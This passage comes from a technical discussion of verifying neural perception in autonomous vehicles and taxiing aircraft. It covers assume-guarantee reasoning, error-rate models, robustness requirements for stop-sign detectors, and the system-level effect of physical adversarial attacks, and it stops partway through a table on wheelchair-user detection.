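A 90% accuracy requirement would accept the only network that lets the car leave the lane and reject two that always keep it in. The right requirement for this car is that the network never makes two wrong estimates in a row on the same side, which cannot be stated as an accuracy figure.

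### The weakest assumption

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a safety proof into two parts. Engineers first show that the vehicle and its controller are safe as long as the network's outputs satisfy some assumption, and then show that the outputs satisfy it. Assuming that every output is correct would usually be enough to prove the first part, but no real network could meet that assumption. The most useful assumption is the weakest one, which allows every sequence of outputs that keeps the system safe and forbids all others. For the invented car, the weakest assumption is the rule about two wrong estimates in a row.

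Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest assumption automatically. In outline, the method is:

1. Describe the vehicle and controller as a finite set of states with transitions between them. Mark the unsafe states, and check that the vehicle never reaches one if every estimate is correct.
2. Let the estimates take any value. Mark as unsafe every further state from which the vehicle can reach an unsafe one before the next estimate arrives.
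3. Merge the states that an observer of the network's outputs could not tell apart. If any of them is unsafe, treat the merged state as unsafe.
4. Remove the unsafe states. The output sequences that are still possible form the weakest assumption.

The perception contracts in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* similarly start from a controller that would keep the vehicle within a safe set of states if perception were perfect.

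### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

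In the simplest version, the taxiway has three strips (left, centre and right) and the aircraft has three headings (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller responds to each by steering left, steering right or going straight. The model of the aircraft and controller has 99 states, and the weakest assumption has seven states. With 101 strips, the network has 303 possible outputs, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301 states. A MacBook Air computed this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

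The method also produces rules for single images, which say which outputs are safe for each true position. In the three-strip version, they come to this:

| True position of the aircraft | Safe outputs, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Centre strip, pointing straight ahead | 9 |
| Centre strip, pointing to one side | 6 |
| Outer strip, pointing straight ahead | 6 |
| Outer strip, pointing outwards | 3 |

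When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, any output is safe, because there is room to correct one wrong turn. When it is near the edge and pointing outwards, only the three outputs that make the controller steer back are safe. The network can still get the distance wrong in that case. For example, if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, an output that places it in the centre strip is safe as long as the heading is correct.

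A network could therefore be wrong every time the aircraft is in the middle of the taxiway and pointing straight ahead, and still be safe if it follows the rules everywhere else. The aircraft would zigzag, which would be unpleasant for passengers, but it would stay on the taxiway. An ordinary accuracy score counts an error in the middle the same as an error at the edge.

### Requirement, test and monitor

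Engineers can use the weakest assumption as a requirement on the network. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industry partner already uses the single-image rules to help set requirements for networks. Testers can also use the assumption as a test oracle, a means of deciding whether each test result is acceptable. They can check a recorded sequence of outputs against the full assumption, or separate images against the single-image rules. These rules are stricter, so a network that always follows them also satisfies the assumption.

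Third, the assumption can serve as a run-time monitor that stops the aircraft when an output would violate it. A monitor usually has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it needs a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed that, with such a monitor, the modelled aircraft never left the taxiway.

This result depends heavily on a simplified model, in which the aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded. The monitor can therefore compute the true position from the commands alone. The sizes reported above are consistent with this explanation, since the assumption has exactly one state for each position the aircraft can reach. Wind and uneven braking make a real aircraft's position less certain, so its monitor would have to forbid more outputs. In some systems, no sequence of outputs is guaranteed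 to be safe, so the assumption is empty.

Even in the simplified model, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. It rises much more slowly with a more accurate network, so accuracy still determines whether the aircraft is useful.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

The weakest assumption separates safe sequences of outputs from unsafe ones. Any real network will sometimes produce an unsafe sequence, so engineers also need to know how often it does.

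Suppose the invented car's network makes errors at random, 5% of the time to the left and 5% to the right. On average, the car leaves its lane after 210 estimates, or 21 seconds. If the network is 99% accurate instead of 90%, the average is 20,100 estimates, or about 34 minutes. A tenfold reduction in errors keeps the car in its lane almost a hundred times longer, because it takes two errors to leave the lane. A probabilistic model checker, such as the program PRISM, can do such calculations for systems with thousands of states.

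Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the taxiing aircraft with PRISM, this time using five strips. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it gave each output for each true position. They then replaced the camera and network in the model with the resulting table of error rates.

The calculation adds the probabilities of all the paths to an unsafe state. For example, when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the published rates give a 27% chance that the controller will steer right for no reason. From the aircraft's new position, there is a 3.7% chance that the controller will steer right again and take the aircraft past 35 degrees. The probability of this path is the product of the two, about 1%.

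The network placed the aircraft in the correct strip in 62% of images and got the heading right in 70%. These are averages, and the rates differ greatly between the two edges of the taxiway. The last row of the table below combines the published error rates with the controller's rules, treating distance and heading errors as independent, as the study does.

| | Far left, pointing left | Far right, pointing right |
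|---|---|---|
| Network reports the correct strip | 25% | 36% |
| Network reports the correct heading | 96% | 52% |
| Next command takes the aircraft off the taxiway or past 35 degrees | 1.7% | 20% |

The network is better at judging distance on the far right, yet the aircraft is about 12 times as likely to get into trouble there. On the left, the correct heading is usually enough to make the controller steer back. To make this system safer, developers should therefore work on headings to the right before improving the distance estimates.

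Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails, the system takes another, stopping after a set number of consecutive failures. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network was somewhat more accurate, at 66% for distance and 76% for heading. The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far also fell.

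### Automatic braking

Measured error rates are estimates, so engineers add a statistical margin on each side to get a confidence interval. Detection rates also change with distance, but a model checker needs distances grouped into a limited number of bins. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a synthetic example in which the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. An average of 50% for the whole bin would be too low at 30 metres and too high at 40.

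Cleaveland and colleagues give each bin a range of possible detection rates instead of a single rate. They calculate a confidence interval from the data, then widen it by the estimated change in the detection rate across the bin. The model checker calculates a lower limit on the probability of avoiding a crash from the worst combination of rates within these ranges, and an upper limit from the best combination. The interval for a narrower bin needs less widening, but it starts out wider because the bin contains fewer images.

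They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11 and a stationary red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detection rates, they made 500 drives at a constant 6 metres a second, which gave 181,000 data points. They then made 500 drives with automatic braking, starting 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres a second, and 330 of them ended in a crash. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of avoiding a crash was therefore 30% to 38%.

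The method's predicted range contained this interval for every bin width tested. An earlier method that used single detection rates never gave a range containing the true probability. Confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for small bins.

A crash rate of 66% would be terrible for a real braking system, but it does not prevent a fair test of the predictions. A prediction can be correct just because its range is wide, and in the synthetic example the ranges became quite wide for larger bins. The main weakness is the data. The confidence intervals assume that the 181,000 data points are independent, but they come from only 500 drives. All of them show the same car, so they can't be used to judge how well YOLO11 would detect a pedestrian.

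### Errors that last

Using a table of error rates also means assuming that the network's next output depends only on the vehicle's current state, regardless of whether the previous output was wrong. This hides the difference between the two 90% accurate networks in the invented car. If all their errors are to the left, both networks have the same table, so the calculation predicts that the car will leave the lane after 110 estimates on average with either one, when it actually leaves after 92 with one network and never leaves with the other.

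TaxiNet's added check would probably make the system abort more often than calculated, because low sun can make several images in a row fail the check.

One remedy is to collect statistics on whole journeys. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. Suppose engineers record the largest position error in each of 99 journeys. If the next journey is under the same conditions, there is at least a 95% chance that its largest error will not exceed the 95th-smallest of those values. This holds even if errors cluster within a journey, because each journey contributes only one value. Engineers can then calculate every position the vehicle could reach with errors up to that bound.

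A single error bound for the whole journey is often too pessimistic, since a camera image may be blurred only at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the vehicle's states into regions with separate bounds, chosen so that all of them hold throughout a journey with the required confidence. They tested this on a standard control problem about driving a car up a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. In both tests, the calculated set of reachable positions was much smaller than with an earlier method that varied the bounds over time.

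The method needs a lot of data if failures must be very rare. To get an error bound that fails in no more than one journey in a million, engineers would have to record at least 999,999 journeys.

### Changing light

Error rates measured on one set of images may be wrong for particular conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They made a separate table of error rates for each condition and calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps. The figures below assume at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

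| Light in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark night. Separate tables also account for some of the persistence of errors, because an aircraft in the dark stays in the dark for the whole period.

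Watson and colleagues repeated the analysis for a simulated racing car on different types of track. The probability of failure was 34% for four left turns in a row and 7% for four right turns. They suggest that it may be acceptable to use the car only on clockwise circuits, which would restrict its operational design domain (ODD).

The order of conditions is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds for any order. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, the probability over *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They also have to show that each period leaves the aircraft in a condition for which the same ε applies to the next. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark periods, they found an ε of 0.306, which gives a limit of 97% after ten periods, too high to be useful as a safety guarantee.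 For bright periods alone, an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of just under 10%. Watson and colleagues warn against taking these figures literally, because their models are highly simplified. Their method also treats light as either bright or dark, so it does not cover a gradual change at dusk.

### Moving to a new place

Even separate tables may not apply at a new airport. Published safety guarantees often don't mention this kind of dependence. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on machines controlled by software, found that safety guarantees came with explicit assumptions about perception less often than claims about feasibility and performance did. Many analyses seem to assume that sensing is accurate.

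In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a test of whether the original error rates still apply in a new environment. As in the braking study, they first calculate a range for each error rate and a lower limit on the probability of safe operation. They then collect data in the new environment and work out which error rates are plausible there. The share of these that falls within the original ranges measures how well the old model fits. The result is a statement such as "with 71% confidence that the model still applies, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

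The method was tested on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target. In four tests in the original environment, the vehicle always succeeded, and confidence in the model was between 65% and 78%. In ten tests with biased position estimates, the vehicle succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time, and confidence fell to zero in every test.

These changes were large, since even the smallest bias, 2.45 units, exceeded the target's radius of 2 units. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the original model. They also summarise the fit by its median over all positions, so that positions with little data don't dominate the result. The median can stay high even if the model no longer fits in almost half the positions. On a taxiway, these could include all the positions near the edge, so a safety argument should include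 a separate measure of the fit there.

### The size of the calculation

A coarse model can also make a safe system look dangerous. Peper and colleagues divided their vehicle's surroundings into square tiles and calculated a lower limit on the probability of success. Reducing the tiles' sides from 1 unit to 0.5 raised that limit from 3.6% to 99.98%, with no change to the vehicle.

Halving the width of each tile gives four times as many tiles in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four. A model of the car at the crossing needs at least four dimensions, for the position and speed of both the car and the pedestrian. Each tile also needs its own data. Peper and colleagues collected 200 estimates per tile. Calculating confidence intervals adds computing time. In the 2023 closed-loop study of TaxiNet, PRISM analysed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second using single error rates, but a tool that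 calculated confidence intervals could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

Some recent work avoids error tables by analysing the actual network together with a model of its camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, model the camera with a small image generator, which they train to take the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting, as inputs, each with a stated range. They then calculate bounds on how the camera, network and vehicle could behave under any conditions in those ranges. The conditions can change or stay the same from one step to the next, so the analysis also covers lasting errors.

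On an emergency braking benchmark, an earlier tool could not decide whether 38% of the starting states were safe. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them using the same image generator. On a colour version that nobody had verified before, they used their own generator and decided over 80% of the states. A decided state may be safe or unsafe, so these figures measure how many states the analysis can decide, not how safe the braking system is.

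Akinwande and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generated images are faithful. If the generator can vary the lighting but has never produced a pedestrian in a dark coat, the proof does not cover pedestrians in dark coats.

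## Writing a robustness requirement for the conditions of use

TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading far more accurately in bright images than in dark ones. If a requirement gives one accuracy figure without specifying the lighting, testers can make the same network pass or fail by choosing different images. A robustness requirement prevents this by specifying the conditions in which the figure must hold. It must also state which of the two meanings of robustness it uses.

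### The same output for every nearby input

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the usual machine-learning definition. A classifier *f* is ε-robust at an input *x* if every input *x′* within a distance ε of *x* gets the same output:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Whoever writes the requirement has to choose the distance *d*. A common choice for images is the largest change to any single colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, and many tests set ε to 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8. Most people would hardly notice the difference. Another choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

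The definition applies to one input at a time. *Safety* points out that no useful model is robust at every input. A model that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs has to switch its answer somewhere, and it is not robust at images close to that boundary. Researchers therefore measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which the model is both correct and ε-robust.

Testers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly, so they look for upper and lower limits. An attack is a search for a nearby input that changes the output. If the search fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no such input exists within a given distance. The share of inputs that have both a certificate and a correct output is a lower limit.

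One certificate that takes little compute uses the network's Lipschitz constant *L*, which bounds how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin *m*, no change smaller than m/(L√2) in Euclidean distance can alter the answer. For example, if "stop sign" scores 3.0 and the next class scores 1.6, the certified distance is about 1 when *L* is 1 and about 0.01 when *L* is 100. For an ordinary network, the available estimates of *L* are usually much too large to give a useful certificate, so developers have to design the network to keep *L* small and train it to produce wide margins.

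### Scores on the benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks. Its most popular track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with shifts of up to 8/255. The National Academies observed in 2025 that nobody had got much beyond 70% robust accuracy on this benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best result of 75.28%, from a model that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

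Bunzel also measured how much this robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On average, the 98 models in the track were right on 87.5% of these images, 7.6 percentage points less than the same or a similar network with ordinary training, so they made about two and a half times as many errors. The images are photographs of single objects, so the figure may not carry over to pedestrian detectors. But a supplier who trains a detector to resist tiny changes should also report how many more people it misses in normal use.

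Certified results are lower, or come from smaller networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested a small network that was right on 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. For shifts of a single step, it proved that robust accuracy was at least 50%, and attacks showed that it was at most 51%. The method took about five minutes per CIFAR-10 image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reached a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 for a Euclidean distance of 0.75. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a network of only seven layers, in line with recent practice. The National Academies conclude that formal methods cover very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

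The permitted changes are also much smaller than those a car encounters. If dusk halves the brightness of an image, a colour value of 200 falls by 100 steps, more than twelve times the permitted eight. A robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 is therefore no evidence of how well the component performs at dusk. RobustBench has a separate track for common corruptions, which are closer to the changes a car encounters. *Safety* recommends starting with the question "Robust against what?" and defining a distance for each expected change, such as blur from rain on the lens or the tilt of a bent sign.

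### The same requirement in every condition

The machine-learning definition of robustness compares a model's outputs on two nearby inputs, regardless of whether either output is correct. In the safety sense, a component is robust if it keeps meeting its requirement across the operational design domain (ODD) and under foreseeable faults. This definition compares outputs with what is on the road, and it sometimes requires the output to change. If a pedestrian at a crossing takes one step forward, few pixels change, but the bounding box around her has to move.

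A detector can be robust in one sense without the other:

| | Requirement holds across the ODD | Requirement fails in part of the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Small changes do not alter the output** | The detector finds the woman by day, at dusk and through a dirty lens, and pixel noise makes no difference | The detector takes her dark coat for a shadow, and no small change to the image corrects it |
| **Small changes alter the output** | Noise flips her label between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", but the car keeps tracking her and brakes for both | Noise makes her box disappear by day, and at dusk the detector misses her for two seconds |

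The model in the top right cell gives stable but wrong outputs. Brau and colleagues warn that a certificate shows that an output is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong model's mistakes will be certified too. Certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the model is running. Robust accuracy partly solves this problem because it counts only correct outputs. However, it needs labelled images, and it covers the dark coat only if the test set contains one.

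The bottom left cell depends on the rest of the car. A changing label is harmless if the tracker keeps the woman's history, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do. With a tracker that does, this detector would score poorly on robust accuracy even though it meets its safety requirement.

### Requirements for detecting a stop sign

Hawkins works through a robustness requirement for a stop-sign detector in the example for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The vehicle's safety analysis produces three requirements for the component:

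- It detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It rarely detects a stop sign where there is none.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres has to be long enough for a comfortable stop, but the example gives no speed. With one second to react and braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to about 69 km/h. A faster road would need a longer distance.

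At 50 km/h the car covers the 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames a second. The 95% is ambiguous in the same way as the one-in-five rule for the pedestrian crossing. If it applies to each approach, the detector may miss the sign in up to eight of those frames, but if it is an average over all approaches, the detector may miss one sign in twenty completely.

The BSI wording of the second requirement is also unclear. It forbids detecting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be read as permitting a false sign in 98% of frames. Paterson and colleagues use the same example but correctly require the probability of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame. At 30 frames a second, this still permits up to 18 false detections a minute, so the requirement makes sense only if a later component discards signs that appear in a single frame.

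### One score for three requirements

Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a single one for the model: its mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90. Hawkins argues that mAP combines recall, precision and box placement, which correspond to the three requirements. But a model can reach 0.90 and still violate any of the three requirements.

**Missed signs.** mAP averages precision over levels of recall, counting precision as zero at levels the detector never reaches. A detector that finds 90% of signs with no false alarms, but cannot find the other 10% at any confidence threshold, scores 0.90 and passes, even though the safety requirement is to find 95%. A detector with a higher score can also fail the requirement if the car uses a confidence threshold at which recall is low.

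**False detections.** Precision depends on how many test images contain a sign. Suppose a detector finds signs in 95% of the frames that have one and reports a false sign in 1% of those that don't. If half of the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 99%. If only one frame in 100 does, as might happen in ordinary driving, its precision is 49%. Its mAP would normally fall too, although the detector is the same. A threshold of 0.90 therefore has no fixed relation to the 1% limit unless the requirement also fixes the mix of images.

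mAP measures how well boxes overlap in the image, not how far a sign is from its reported position in metres. Suppose the car judges distance from box size, and a box centred on a sign 80 metres away has only half the correct area. Its overlap is 50%, a common cut-off for a correct detection, yet the sign would seem to be 113 metres away. With 90% overlap, the error is still more than 4 metres. Keeping it within 1.2 metres requires about 97% overlap. A car that gets the distance from a map or a laser sensor does not need such precise boxes, but the position requirement then applies partly to that source.

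Hawkins recognises that the threshold needs justification, and asks developers to show that an overlap poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But safety requires the converse, that every violation of the 1.2-metre limit causes the model to fail the mAP requirement. Otherwise, some dangerous models will pass.

Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single threshold can rarely represent safe performance and that developers should consider several metrics. The example would be safer if it followed this advice and kept three separate requirements for the model, all measured at the confidence threshold the car will use. mAP would still be useful for comparing candidate models during development.

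### Six conditions and 1,728 combinations

The robustness requirement in the example is that the model must achieve the same mAP over six features of the road environment:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 degrees |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
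| Damage | None, minor, severe |

This is much closer to the safety sense of robustness than a limit on pixel changes, but it requires a lot of testing. The values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has 43 classes of traffic sign, which makes 74,304 cases to test. It has only about 52,000 images, so some cases would have no image even if developers could spread the images evenly.

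Some combinations hardly ever occur, such as bright light in dense fog, and Hawkins asks for data only on the viable ones. Developers can fill gaps with artificial images, as in the example. They can also aim to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. There are only 183 pairs, and because each image covers several, 1,200 evenly spread images would give each pair about 100. But covering pairs can miss dangerous combinations of three values, so Hawkins adds images of the combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

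"Over the features and ranges" could mean in each combination or on average over all of them. An average would hide a model's failure in fog, so the requirement should state that the figure must hold in each condition separately.

The six features also leave out faults in the car. Dirt on the lens, a misaligned camera and an ageing sensor are all foreseeable, and robustness in the safety sense covers them. A complete requirement would state how much dirt the model has to tolerate and how much dirt requires the software that runs before it to reject the image, with no gap between the two amounts.

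### From haze to visibility

The team in the example considered fog particularly difficult for the car's camera. They added increasing amounts of artificial haze to the test images and used DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to find where the model began to fail. The selected model kept its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Whether this is a pass depends on how much fog a haze value of 0.5 represents on a road. The requirement describes fog as "low", "medium" or "high", but the example does not relate these words to the haze scale or to visibility in metres. The value 0.5 is therefore not enough to determine when a car has to slow down.

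Engineers could make the conversion if they knew how the haze was generated. Suppose a level of 0.5 removes half the sign's contrast. Fog reduces contrast with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the light from a source gets through. A sign at distance *d* then keeps half its contrast if visibility is about 4.3 × *d*. The distance at which the car needs to see the sign depends on the car's speed. The table again assumes one second to react and braking at 3 m/s².

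| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Lowest visibility at which the sign keeps half its contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 69 km/h | 80 m | 350 m |
| 50 km/h | 46 m | 200 m |
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 86 m |

On these assumptions, the same model could be used in much thicker fog if the car slowed down, because it would not need to see the sign from so far away. The table is only a sketch, since an mAP of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that the model finds 95% of signs, and real fog also scatters headlights and wets the lens. But a vehicle team can write limits on speed and visibility into an ODD. Hawkins also mentions that if the model can't cope with thick fog, the teams may agree that the car should operate only up to a certain level of it.

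### Separate requirements for parts of the ODD

Under AMLAS, the York method behind the stop-sign example, a model needs at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set the score, and robustness requirements set the conditions in which the model has to achieve it. Shahbeigi and colleagues explicitly depart from this in their lane-keeping study. They divide the ODD into partial operational domains, such as "highway, sunny" and "highway, raining", and set performance requirements for each. The partial domains together cover the ODD, and a model is robust if it meets the requirements in all of them.

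Engineers start with one subdomain and create new ones by changing attributes that affect the model. Road surface quality affects lane detection, so it belongs in the scheme, while air temperature probably doesn't. Engineers record the attributes they leave out so that a reviewer can check the omissions. If a test shows that another attribute matters, they add it and update the requirements.

If the AMLAS robustness requirement has to hold in each combination of conditions, it amounts to setting the same threshold for every subdomain. The main advantage of the newer proposal is that thresholds can differ. A car that drives at 30 km/h in thick fog only needs to detect signs from 20 metres away, and demanding 80 metres would either rule out a safe car or lead developers to focus on the wrong images. The requirement should be stricter than average in places such as outside a school, where a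 child is more likely to be injured if the car misses a sign.

Combinations of conditions remain a problem under the proposal. If engineers varied the six stop-sign features one at a time from a clear, normal day, they would need only 16 subdomains instead of 1,728. Every value in the table would appear in at least one subdomain, but none would combine fog with darkness. Shahbeigi and colleagues warn about the growth in combinations and suggest omitting irrelevant attributes, but they leave the method for specifying subdomains to later work. They give numerical requirements only for the starting subdomain, so the study doesn't show how much the thresholds would vary between subdomains.

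### A human driver as the yardstick

Hawkins says a model should be at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. Paterson and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, with a "careful and competent" driver, for deciding how many missed signs are acceptable in the first place.

This rule has advantages over choosing a level of haze or a value of ε. It ties the range of conditions to what people can observe and justifies a limit on them, because an image in which nobody could find the sign is not a fair test of a camera. Engineers can also measure it by showing the same images to people and to the model and comparing where each begins to fail. The BSI example includes no such measurement, so the haze result alone does not show that the model is as good as a driver.

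However, a car that sees as well as a person is not necessarily as safe as one driven by a person. Suppose people can find 70% of stop signs from 80 metres away in fog. A model that also finds 70% matches human performance but fails the 95% requirement. People cope because they slow down, remember the junction, or notice the car in front braking. An automated car that sees equally well but keeps its speed will be more dangerous than a human driver.

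A model can also match people on average while making different mistakes. It may find more signs than people do in fog and still miss one covered in stickers that any driver would recognise. A stricter requirement, and probably a more useful one for safety, is that the model find every sign that nearly all the people in the test found. Where people can't see the sign either, the vehicle team still has to deal with the hazard.

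Human performance may also be too lenient a standard. If society expects automated cars to cause a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, as Gottschalk and colleagues assumed, matching human perception will be enough only if the rest of the car achieves that reduction.

### Attacks on a detector and their effect on the car

Security researchers have produced printed patterns that make detectors miss stop signs, and they usually report how often the detector fails in single frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined whether these failures would make a car drive past the stop line.

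The study measured detection rates for five representative combinations of attack and detector, using real signs at distances from 4 to 45 metres. It then applied these rates in a simulator to a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in between 5% and 71% of frames, about 45% on average. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed for each combination, and never passed the stop line.

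This was because most of the misses occurred where they did little harm. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one case the attacked detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

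The zero may understate the risk, because the simulation treated misses as independent from frame to frame. If misses are independent and occur in 10% of frames, a tracker is almost certain to see the sign several times within five metres. But a printed pattern and the light on the sign persist from one frame to the next, so real misses could occur in consecutive frames. Replaying the actual sequence of detections would give better evidence.

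Tests on production cars suggest a similar conclusion. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four models from leading car brands in the US. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle. Their overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against particular functions, so the average understates the risk for cars with those functions.

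A likely reason for the low overall rate is that many of the commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to prevent even a single correct detection. Memory also makes it easier for a false sign to register, because one false detection is enough. If a detector reports a false stop sign in 1% of frames, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 173 frames is 82%. A 1% limit that is acceptable with a tracker that ignores single-frame detections would be far too loose for a system that keeps every detection in memory.

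These results do not apply to every design. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which altered road surfaces made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. End-to-end networks may have no separate tracker to compensate for a missed detection, and *AD²* (2026) found that attacks considerably worsened the driving of such systems in closed-loop simulation. Natural conditions can also cause perception errors. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tests lane perception on misleading road scenes and then tests OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, on them in a simulator.

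Tests of the whole vehicle are still uncommon. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, began with a database search that returned 9,748 papers and ended with 21 that were highly relevant to failures of the whole system. Some newer work, such as *AdROD* (2026), does include the whole system. *AdROD* starts from the finding that a traffic violation takes a sustained run of missed detections, and tests a defence for object detectors with the car's perception and control working together.

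A high rate of misses under attack does not by itself show that the car is unsafe. A car that withstands the published attacks may still be vulnerable to one that causes a miss when the car has to decide whether to brake. Low sun at a junction could also cause a miss at that moment, without any attacker. A robustness requirement should therefore name the distances at which a miss matters most and have engineers test the whole car under the conditions most likely to cause misses at those distances.

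### Reliability or safety

*Safety* argues that robustness is "fundamentally about reliability, not safety". Robustness makes failures rarer without limiting the harm they do, like thicker walls on a gas tank. The textbook would use robustness checks to trigger a backup, but it argues that the checks alone do not support any claim about the system's safety.

Safety methods seem to take the opposite view. AMLAS makes robustness requirements a mandatory part of the safety argument. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the weaknesses an AI team must report include failures of robustness in the safety sense. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, both this standard and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, emphasise the link between model errors and failures of the whole system.

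Much of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "robustness". The textbook defines it as an unchanged output for nearby inputs. A detector can meet that definition by giving the same wrong output for all of them, so meeting it can't establish safety. In AMLAS, robustness means that a requirement derived from a hazard still holds in rain, fog and glare.

The textbook's objection still partly applies to the AMLAS version. The detector specified for 40 metres could meet its specification in every permitted condition, but a car that needs 50 metres to stop would still be dangerous with it. Robustness is relevant to safety in the stop-sign example because the 80 metres is derived from the car's speed and brakes, and the 95% from the number of signs the car may miss.

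The same test applies to robustness in the machine-learning sense. If the hazard analysis finds that sensor noise or a deliberate attack could hide a pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision, a limit on how much small input changes affect the output can be a safety requirement. The maximum size of those changes, ε, should come from the measured noise of the camera or from what an attacker could realistically do. If a supplier can't explain why it chose an ε of 8/255, the value probably came from a benchmark.

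## Choosing measures that track harm

A robustness requirement can specify the right conditions and distances but still use the wrong measure. Recall and mAP can improve without making the car safer, because they also count errors that can't hurt anyone. The single mAP threshold for stop signs had this weakness, as does any average over errors with very different consequences.

### Half the misses among 1% of the people

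Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. A detector finds 99.5% of the people on foot and half of the wheelchair users. Its recall is 99.0%, which looks excellent, but half of its misses are wheelchair users. The developers then train a new version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People on foot found, out of 9,900 | 9,850 (99.5%) | 9,890 (99.9%) |
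| Wheelchair users found, out of 100 | 50 | 30 |
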